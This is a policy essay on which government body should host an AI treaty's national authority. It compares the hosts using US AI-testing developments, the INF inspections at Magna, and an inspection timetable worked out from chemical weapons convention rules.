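A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing, but the letter cited the Journal's report and so doesn't independently confirm the pause. The Associated Press provided better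 evidence in November, when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was ready. An official said the government had met the deadline and was discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The tests cover only hacking. Outsiders could not judge them because the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

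On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That week Trump also met the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

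The task force followed on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, will also take part, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it may have less authority than its name suggests.

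The November report is the weakest evidence in the table but the most important for the centre's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which the article doesn't name. The centre still formally belongs to Commerce, but it had no permanent director to resist such a request. The administration had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. Mitchell describes the April episode more gently, as a change of plan.

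### The administration's reasons

The June order describes advanced AI as a source of national strength that also creates security problems for several agencies to handle together. Its stated aims include protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also lists stronger cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

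The NSA is a sensible choice for that purpose, because people who defend military networks are well placed to judge whether a model can break into one. The order's safeguards for companies are also reasonable, since access to a model comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk.

The administration has said much less about the centre. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it, saying only that Trump had established the task force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Secrecy may explain the reported pause in publication, because a public report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker, but it would not justify stopping every report. Budd valued the centre's published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models because they warned American businesses about security flaws.

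People outside the administration disagree about the centre's informal link to the White House. Critics fear that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and the second argument is attractive because the centre's budget is only $10 million a year.

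### Why a security agency might suit a treaty

A treaty authority would need staff with clearances and secure rooms and computers, all of which security agencies already have. Its files would list every large computing site in the country and the number of chips at each, and would include some account of how companies train their models. A foreign spy would learn more from those files than from breaking into any one company. An office in an ordinary ministry could build secure rooms, but that would take time, and its staff would have to wait for clearances.

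These agencies also understand how technology is stolen. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data used to train models. An escort from a security agency would be more likely than a trade official to notice that an inspector's measuring device contained a transmitter, or that a question about cooling was meant to reveal details of chip design.

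The third advantage is knowledge of other countries' programmes. A treaty member has to judge foreign declarations as well as prepare its own. Suppose a rival declares 5,000 advanced chips, but shipping records and intercepted messages suggest that it bought 20,000. A foreign ministry would need the intelligence agencies to tell it about the discrepancy. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would have required the Pentagon to create a team to monitor advanced AI in China and other adversary states, with help from the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. Such a team would be useful under a treaty wherever the national authority sat.

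A security agency hosting the authority would also know about its own state's secret computing sites, so if it left out a classified data centre, the omission would be deliberate. An authority in a civilian ministry, such as Japan's METI, could leave one out simply because nobody had told it the site existed.

But another host could get most of this from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's standards for assessing models. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the security agencies, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. A treaty authority in a civilian ministry could use the same laboratories. The federation concedes that the review would add time and expense. That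 is acceptable before a model's release but harder to accept before an inspection the next morning.

### Secrecy and the duty to spy

The NSA's role under the June order would not work under a treaty. Its director helps set a secret threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. Secrecy would be a worse problem under a treaty, because other states must know the threshold to tell whether the United States has kept to it. A treaty limit such as 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to be public.

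Secrecy would also make disputes harder to settle. If another government said that an American site was missing from the declaration, the host would have to show why the site was exempt or admit the error. An agency that could answer only that the evidence was classified could not rebut the accusation. Commerce and State officials also work with secret material, but keeping it secret is not their main job.

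A host with a duty to collect intelligence creates a different problem, because foreign inspectors would assume that their escorts were studying them. They might expect the host to copy the data on their laptops or try to recruit them. The host could also learn how the inspectors detect hidden training runs and tell colleagues who run secret sites. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and the disclosure in 1999 badly damaged trust in the inspectors. The inspecting side did the spying in that case, but a government that knew about it would still be wary of having intelligence officers host its inspectors.

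Foreign companies would share the worry. A European firm renting an American data centre might accept a visit by international inspectors but object to an NSA escort reading its training code. American firms work with the security agencies more often, and may trust them to keep secrets from China but fear that the agencies want the technology for themselves. The evidence of what American companies want is indirect. Budd called the civilian centre a trusted resource for leading developers, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence for a civilian technical body, though companies may also like the centre because it can't punish them.

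Security agencies want to use advanced AI themselves. A presidential memorandum in June told them to adopt the best commercial systems faster, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If a security agency hosted the treaty authority, it might have to declare, or even stop, a training run that its own colleagues were waiting for. Its knowledge of secret sites is therefore an advantage only if somebody can make it report them. Another ministry could not easily tell that a site had gone unreported, and the other treaty members would depend on their own spies to find it.

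The task force includes both the intelligence director and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. If the task force supervised a treaty authority, a company might fear that an inspection could lead to both spying and a fine. Congress allowed the FBI into chemical plant inspections but excluded regulators of this kind.

A security agency would not automatically have much legal power over companies if it hosted the authority. The June order created no right to demand a model or enter a data centre. Under a treaty, Congress would have to grant such powers, and it might hesitate to let an intelligence agency search American businesses. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from a legal policy institute, argues that cuts to agencies, conflicting aims and the influence of outside interests had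 already weakened trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

An informal link to the White House makes all of this worse, because Congress and foreign governments can't read an unwritten arrangement. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton and the White House science director to give the centre enough money and experts. They also wanted the centre and the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently, alongside qualified private testers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Independent testing therefore has some support in both parties.

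In September the White House kept new models from Britain's institute for 17 days, although Britain is one of the United States' closest allies. An inspectorate with Chinese staff could expect to wait longer if the same officials decided when it got access.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency is the best reason to think that a defence host could work. It was created in January 1988 to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles.

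The arrangement protected Hercules mainly by keeping the inspectors outside, at the plant's gates and around its perimeter. They could measure departing vehicles and look inside those large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage, but they had no right to tour the workshops. This mattered because Hercules was making motors there for other missiles, including the navy's Trident. The inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant if their American escorts agreed. In the 1990s the agency also ran a Pentagon programme that advised defence contractors on protecting their secrets during inspections.

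The agency had security expertise without being an intelligence service. Some of its senior officials came from the State Department, the arms control agency and the FBI, which handled the risk of spying. Its first director, General Roland Lajoie, had earlier led an American military mission that observed Soviet forces in East Germany. The Soviets almost certainly knew he was not a neutral civil servant, but they worked with his agency anyway. Their own inspections were also run by military officers, and they wanted the same access in return.

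That exchange did not remove every dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk before American inspectors could examine the canisters with a new X-ray machine. The two governments had disagreed about how to use the machine, and the Soviets worried about what its images would reveal about a missile the treaty allowed. The two sides then agreed on a procedure. A security host can be obstructive and still keep a treaty going, as long as each side can make the other equally uncomfortable.

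The inspections continued until the treaty's 13-year period ended in May 2001. A full team of 30 inspectors for that long would have required 390 years of staff time at the Utah plant alone, and American escorts had to be available throughout. An AI treaty with inspectors permanently on site, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would need the same commitment at many more places. If ten large data centres each needed four escorts on duty at all hours, filling those 40 posts would take at least 168 people working 40 hours a week. At $200,000 a person, they would cost about $34 million a year, more than three times the American testing centre's entire budget.

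The protection at Magna would also be harder to reproduce. A missile stage is metres long and has to leave through a gate, but a trained model can be sent over a cable. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could count chips and perhaps monitor the electricity supply, but they could not tell whether the chips were training a banned model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would have to go inside and examine logs or code, the things a developer most wants to hide. The Pentagon's experience is therefore good evidence that defence officials can supervise foreign inspectors for years, but much weaker evidence that they could protect a software company's secrets while doing so.

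The INF agency also had an advantage over the NSA because carrying out treaties was its whole job. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's computing sites, a similar agency could recruit defence, diplomatic and counterintelligence staff without also having to gather intelligence or buy AI systems. Even then, the law should bar it from passing companies' secrets to the rest of the Pentagon. The defence connection would help less under a treaty with many members, because many visits would be to countries with no rival to inspect in return.

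### Italy and France

Italy has gone further than the United States in giving a security body legal powers over AI. Its AI law of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency a supervisor of AI systems under the EU's AI Act, with the power to inspect and penalise companies. It is also Italy's contact point for the EU institutions on the act. A separate digital agency oversees the bodies that certify AI products, and financial regulators remain responsible for their own sector.

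Italy's cybersecurity agency answers to the prime minister but is separate from the country's intelligence services. It mostly protects networks and helps organisations recover from attacks. Much of the objection to the NSA therefore doesn't apply, since the agency has no general duty to spy on foreigners. The political objection still applies, and Italy's data protection authority had asked for the AI role, citing its own independence from the government.

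The Italian law offers little evidence so far of how leading developers would treat a security host. Their general-purpose models fall under the EU's AI Office instead, and the rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet, so most companies have not had a serious inspection. A hospital software firm might be content with a cybersecurity inspector who helped it fix a weakness, but its reaction would be a poor guide to how Google or OpenAI would feel about opening a training site to inspectors.

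France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, has a weaker role. It evaluates AI and researches its risks but has no regulatory powers. The government announced it in January 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies rather than a new agency. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate steer it jointly. Its members include the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms.

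A developer that helps INESIA with a test therefore does so voluntarily. Its cooperation would show that it can work with officials linked to national security, but not that it would let them see its code under a legal order. The business directorate's presence may reassure French companies, but a foreign competitor might see it as another reason for caution.

For an AI treaty, the French arrangement would let a government use security expertise without giving a security agency the whole job. The cybersecurity agency could set rules for storing declarations, check the inspectors' equipment and advise companies before a visit. A civilian minister would remain responsible for the figures and for answering other governments. The implementing law should forbid security staff to use a visit to gather intelligence, and let them see a company's code only when their task requires it. The defence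 ministry would still have to make separate declarations for military sites, and the law would require it to tell the national authority that each site exists.

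## The same inspection notice under each host

The five kinds of host are easiest to compare when each handles the same inspection. The example below is invented, but its deadlines come from real rules for chemical plants.

In this example, an AI treaty is in force, and the inspectorate announces a routine visit to a commercial data centre. One company owns the building and its 10,240 chips, which stand in 320 racks of 32. An AI developer rents all the chips to train a model. The national authority receives the notice at 16:00 on a Thursday, and the inspectors will reach the site at 16:00 the following Tuesday, 120 hours later.

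That is the minimum notice for a Schedule 3 chemical plant under the treaty's detailed inspection rules, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The six-hour rule for telling the owner and the four-hour limit for a reply come from US federal regulations (eCFR, *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections*).

| Hours after notice | Day and time | Step |
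|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thursday 17:00 | Deadline for acknowledging the notice |
| 6 | Thursday 22:00 | Deadline for written notice to the companies |
| 10 | Friday 02:00 | Latest time for the companies to consent |
| 24–48 | Friday 16:00 to Saturday 16:00 | Officials arrive to help the site prepare |
| 120 | Tuesday 16:00 | Inspectors reach the site |
| 123 | Tuesday 19:00 | Latest end of the company's briefing |
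| 147 | Wednesday 19:00 | Latest end of the inspection |
| 171 | Thursday 19:00 | Deadline for signing the preliminary findings |

The formalities take ten hours at most, so the government has 110 hours to get a warrant if a company refuses. But a site of this size could finish a banned training run within the notice period, so inspectors would need records that began before the notice arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

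A rented data centre also has two companies that might refuse an inspection. The U.S. Code requires notice both to the owner and to the operator, occupant or agent in charge. The owner controls the doors and the electricity meters, while the developer renting the space has the training logs. The owner could let inspectors count the racks while the developer refused to show what the chips had been used for.

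### The routine visit, host by host

We assume that the developer refuses consent, that each host does its own work immediately, and that a request to another department waits until 09:00 on the next working day.

If the foreign ministry is the authority, a duty officer acknowledges the notice and writes to both companies on Thursday evening. Another department deals with firms, as in the United States, and it asks for consent at 09:00 on Friday. The developer refuses at 13:00. The department must then ask a judge for a warrant, using the foreign ministry's papers on why the inspectorate chose the site. If the judge signs at noon on Monday, the government still has 28 hours to spare.

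The foreign ministry has little to do at the site. Under Commerce Department rules, the leader of the department's escort team decides whether each of the inspectors' requests is reasonable and comments officially on the preliminary findings, according to *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The foreign minister would have to answer abroad for decisions that another minister's staff had made.

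An industry ministry would lose less time. Britain's chemical authority, which sits in the energy ministry, telephones a plant as soon as it receives a notice, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the example, the developer would refuse by about 20:00 on Thursday. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a minister could then authorise the inspection without going to a judge. Police may use reasonable force to help the escorts, and nobody can challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection ends. The minister could sign on Friday morning, more than four days before the inspectors arrive.

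Most of that advantage comes from the law rather than the ministry. A foreign minister with the British power could open the site just as quickly, and an industry ministry that needed an American warrant would gain only a working day or so.

In Britain, two officials and an adviser from a defence laboratory usually escort inspectors, and the authority signs the preliminary findings. An AI authority could replace the adviser with an engineer from the safety institute. An industry ministry is most likely to lose time during the visit, because its escorts may be too patient with the developer's objections. Negotiating over one log for six hours would use a quarter of a 24-hour inspection.

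A regulator can telephone the companies itself and send its own officers. Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* lets authorised officers enter sites that must report under the act, but they need a warrant to use force. A licensing power might work better than force. Scher and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. An AI regulator could order the chips switched off until the developer let the inspectors in. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, an idle day would cost about $490,000, nearly 20 times the daily penalty for obstructing an American chemical inspection.

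The regulator's escorts would decide what the developer could cover, and their leader would sign the findings for the regulator's director. The most likely cause of delay is an argument over who else in the agency will see the developer's information. If the law has not settled this, the developer's lawyers could spend all of Friday and Monday on it.

A technical institute has the opposite difficulty. Its engineers are the best people to decide which parts of a log inspectors need, but they can't compel access to the site. They would pass the refusal on Friday morning to a ministry or regulator whose officials might know nothing about the data centre. A warrant on Monday afternoon would still be in time.

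An engineer from the institute could sign the preliminary findings. Under the chemical weapons rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state's representative signs only to show that he has taken notice of them. The state's written comments on the final report matter more in a dispute, and the institute would need a minister to approve them.

A security agency has staff on duty all night and could acknowledge the notice within minutes. Most such agencies would still need the police, a court or a new law to get into a commercial site. The agency also couldn't spend the five days deciding which inspectors to accept. The chemical treaty lets a state reject people on the inspectorate's standing list, but not after a notice has named them for a visit. The agency's skills would be more useful for checking that list beforehand. Its officers would probably escort the inspectors and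 decide what to hide from view, perhaps hiding too much. The agency would be most likely to lose time at the end, when it had 24 hours to remove secrets from the findings and sign them.

### Deciding what the developer may cover

The chemical rules are a poor guide to managed access in a data centre. During a challenge inspection, they let a state cover computers, log them off and turn off displays if the equipment is unrelated to chemical weapons. The British guide suggests similar measures for unrelated systems during ordinary visits. Many computers in a chemical plant are irrelevant to the inspection, but inspectors visit a data centre to check the computers. An escort who followed the chemical rules too closely could let a developer turn off the systems the inspectors need to examine.

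Choosing racks at random would protect more secrets. If 32 of the 320 racks are running an undeclared job, inspectors who examine 20 have about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 32. If only three racks are running it, the chance falls to about 18%, even though three racks hold 96 chips, six times the limit for unmonitored sites in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The escort who agrees to a sample of 20 therefore needs to understand the statistics as well as the hardware.

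An AI treaty needs a firmer rule on records than the convention sets for Schedule 3 plants, where inspectors see records only if they and the state agree that access would help. American law also keeps research data out of inspections unless the convention requires access. A developer could describe nearly all its training logs as research data, so the treaty should give inspectors a right to see the parts that show how many operations a run used.

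The state and the inspectorate could settle much of this in a facility agreement before any visit. American agreements must list the computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. An agreement is optional for Schedule 3 plants, but it should be compulsory for large data centres. The host would then negotiate over secrets during an ordinary working week, with the developer's engineers present.

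### A challenge inspection at the same data centre

Suppose another government accuses the developer of training a banned model at the site. Under the challenge rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of a declared site within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing can last another three hours. If the notice again came at 16:00 on Thursday, the inspectors would be entitled to access by 07:00 on Saturday, 39 hours later.

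The foreign ministry's arrangement would now be too slow, because its partner department would still get the warrant at noon on Monday, 53 hours late. In the United States the warrant would also be harder to get, because the Justice Department would need a criminal one, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. The treaty requires states to allow as much access as their constitutions permit, so the delay might not be a violation, but the accusing government would probably treat it as one.

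A British minister's authorisation also covers challenge inspections, so a host with that power could open the site on Friday. An Irish officer could enter too, but would need a warrant to force a door. The institute would be in the worst position, since it would depend on another body to get in and on a minister to answer the accusation.

The foreign ministry becomes more useful in other ways. The accusing state can send an observer, who has the right to stay in touch with that state's embassy throughout the inspection. Diplomats are the right people to deal with the observer and answer the accusation. An industry ministry or a security agency would be less convincing, although the security agency could watch the observer for spying.

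If the site was undeclared, the state could delay access for much longer, until 108 hours after the inspectors landed, by arguing over the boundary of the inspection. That is 120 hours after the notice, the same as for the routine visit. The inspection can then take 84 hours, so it could end 192 hours after landing, as a timetable in BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* shows.

The chemical treaty deals with this delay by making the state record the vehicles that leave the site, starting within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. A trained model can leave over a cable, so an AI authority would instead have to preserve training logs and records of electricity use and network traffic. A regulator could order this directly. A foreign ministry or institute would have to ask someone else to do it, and the developer could delete files in the meantime.

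All of this is more speculative than the routine case because, according to the British guide, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. Britain has held practice inspections with the OPCW, and a government with a new AI authority should do the same.

### Five hosts against four tests

The table assumes that each host has the powers and staff it usually has today. A new law could change many of the entries.

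| Host | Expertise | Legal reach | Industry trust | Diplomatic accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Has to borrow engineers | Usually depends on other departments | Rarely fines firms or competes with them, but knows them less well | Its minister can answer for the state |
| Industry ministry | Knows companies; needs help to judge training runs | Can license and inspect if the law names it | Helps firms protect secrets; foreign rivals may suspect favouritism | Can correct errors, but may seem to defend its own firms |
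| Regulator | Knows the companies and can read their technical files | Can demand information and punish refusal | Firms fear that visits will lead to fines | Can explain the facts, but needs a minister to commit the state |
| Technical institute | Understands models best; has less practice in checking chip use | Relies on consent | Firms talk more freely to people who can't punish them | Its director can't speak for the government |
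| Security agency | Knows about espionage and secret sites | Seldom has powers over ordinary companies | Keeps secrets well, but may want the technology | Often can't publish its evidence |

The foreign ministry can fix some of its weakness by borrowing an engineer, and a statute can give an institute the right to enter a data centre. Foreign companies' suspicion of intelligence officers and an industry minister's reluctance to accuse a national champion are harder to overcome.

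### How the ranking changes with the country

In a country that is home to leading developers, the host must be able to challenge a powerful company's figures. A regulator ranks first, provided that a separate unit does the treaty work and a minister answers to other governments. An industry ministry ranks second if its technical institute can start inspections without permission. A foreign ministry that depends on others for both engineers and powers ranks third. A security agency ranks fourth, though it would move up if two rival states were inspecting each other. The institute ranks last as a host, although such a country needs its engineers more than any other country does.

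In a country that has large data centres but no leading developers, the industry ministry has no national champion to protect, but it may not want to upset foreign companies that are deciding where to build. A regulator under the foreign minister, like Australia's treaty office, is the best fit. The foreign ministry itself moves up to second, because many of the disputes will involve a developer based abroad. The industry ministry falls to third, followed by the security agency and the institute, if the country has one.

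Such a country may also be unable to get the logs by itself, because a foreign developer could keep them in its own country. When one state's facility is on another's territory, the chemical inspectorate notifies both states at the same time. An AI treaty could extend this rule to foreign companies that rent data centres, so that the developer's own government would have to help get the logs.

A country with neither should start with its foreign ministry, because the work would mostly be letters, trade figures and an annual statement that the country has nothing large to declare. The industry ministry is a reasonable second choice if it already controls imports. A new regulator or institute would cost too much for so little work, and a security agency would add unnecessary secrecy.

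The number of countries in this last group depends on the treaty's thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that inspections should cover only the largest clusters. Most countries would then have no sites to inspect. Under the 16-chip limit, even a small country would probably have some. One new data centre could also move a country into the second group within a few years.

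Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that Germany, Canada and other governments called for international oversight in September, while the United States abstained. The governments behind the call mostly have less to inspect than the United States. If they set up authorities first, their arrangements may suit inspecting data centres better than inspecting developers, so Washington and Beijing should not assume they can copy them.

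### Which tasks to keep together

One office should receive the notice, contact the companies, ask for entry, lead the escorts, decide what the developer may cover and sign the preliminary findings. These steps happen within about a week, and each depends on knowledge from the one before. An escort who has already heard the developer's worries by phone can negotiate much faster on Tuesday evening.

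Britain's single office already works this way. Even in the United States, one department, Commerce, handles most of the steps from the request for consent to the comments on the findings.

The office that escorts inspectors should also keep the register of sites and compile the declarations, because inspectors will ask the escorts to explain the figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check a data centre's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. For that check, the office would need the building plans on file before inspectors asked for them.

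Other work can go elsewhere:

- The foreign ministry can answer accusations, receive observers and negotiate changes to the treaty.
- The technical institute can estimate training operations and lend engineers to the escorts.
- Police and intelligence agencies can search for undeclared chips, and police can help to open a site.
- The defence ministry can declare its own sites and escort inspectors there.
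- A separate auditor can check declarations if the main office also helps companies protect their secrets.

The auditor should work throughout the year rather than during visits. Requiring its approval for each decision at the site would bring back the delays that a single office avoids.

### What the founding law must settle

The OPCW's model decree covers several of these points for chemicals, but leaves out the deadlines that an AI authority would need.

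- Designation: the law should name the office and the minister who answers for it. It should also require a duty officer at all hours, because one hour is too short to find somebody at a weekend.
- Borrowed powers: it should list the powers of other bodies that the authority can use, and say who may request them. The British act, for example, lets escorts call on the police directly.
- Duty to help: the model decree makes other government bodies support the authority but gives them no time limit. An AI law could allow four hours for a request during an inspection and two working days for other requests.
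- Disputes between ministries: the decree offers the chair of the board a casting vote, which is no help at a data centre at midnight. The leader of the escorts should decide on the spot. A ministry that objects could appeal to one named minister, and the inspection should continue if that minister doesn't reply within two hours.
- Use of information: unauthorised disclosure should be a crime, as it is under the British act. The law should also stop officials from using what escorts learn in unrelated cases, with an exception for serious danger.
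- Budget: the decree allows money from the state budget, fees and international organisations. Fees from a handful of developers would make the authority depend on the companies it checks, so most of its money should come from a budget line that the host's minister can't redirect.
- Reorganisation: the decree has no clause for this. If the government abolishes or merges the host, the staff, files, security clearances and contracts should move with the powers. Inspections already under way should continue, and the inspectorate should have the new contact details before the old ones stop working.

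The law should also say who pays when an inspection interrupts a company's work. The British act lets a minister reimburse costs. For a data centre, those costs could include hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost computing time, so an AI law should cap reimbursement and deny it to a company that caused the delay.

### Signs that a host is failing

The most obvious warnings come from the inspectorate's reports. When OPCW inspectors find a serious error, such as a plant that the state should have declared, they record an "issue requiring further attention", and the state has to correct its declaration. If they can't verify a site because records are missing or access is blocked, they record an "uncertainty". The British guide describes uncertainties as very rare and warns that they suggest to other member states that the country is not complying. The head of the OPCW must also approach a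 state whose national authority cooperates poorly with inspectors.

It is easy to count how often a country files its declarations late. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported that Britain sent its main declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, and received five inspections in 2025 without any unresolved issues. Those are good signs that the office is organised and cooperative.

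To learn whether the authority would catch a lying company, a government should look at who finds the errors in declarations. Small differences between declared and verified figures are common at chemical plants. If an AI authority never corrects a developer's figures and the inspectors keep finding errors, its staff are probably just forwarding what they receive. If it finds errors but the company's next declaration repeats them, the authority may lack the power or the will to insist on corrections.

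Other problems show up inside the office before they appear in a report. Engineering posts stay empty, or escorts have to phone another department to answer basic questions about a log. Developers may ask to hide more from inspectors at each visit, and the escorts may agree every time. A host that permits this fails the companies as well as the treaty, because hiding more makes inspectors suspicious.

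A government can also test the host ministry with an unannounced exercise. It could arrange for a data centre owner to refuse entry on a Friday evening and see how long officials take to get a practice team inside. If the officials still have no legal authority to enter by Saturday morning, the ministry is not ready for a challenge inspection.
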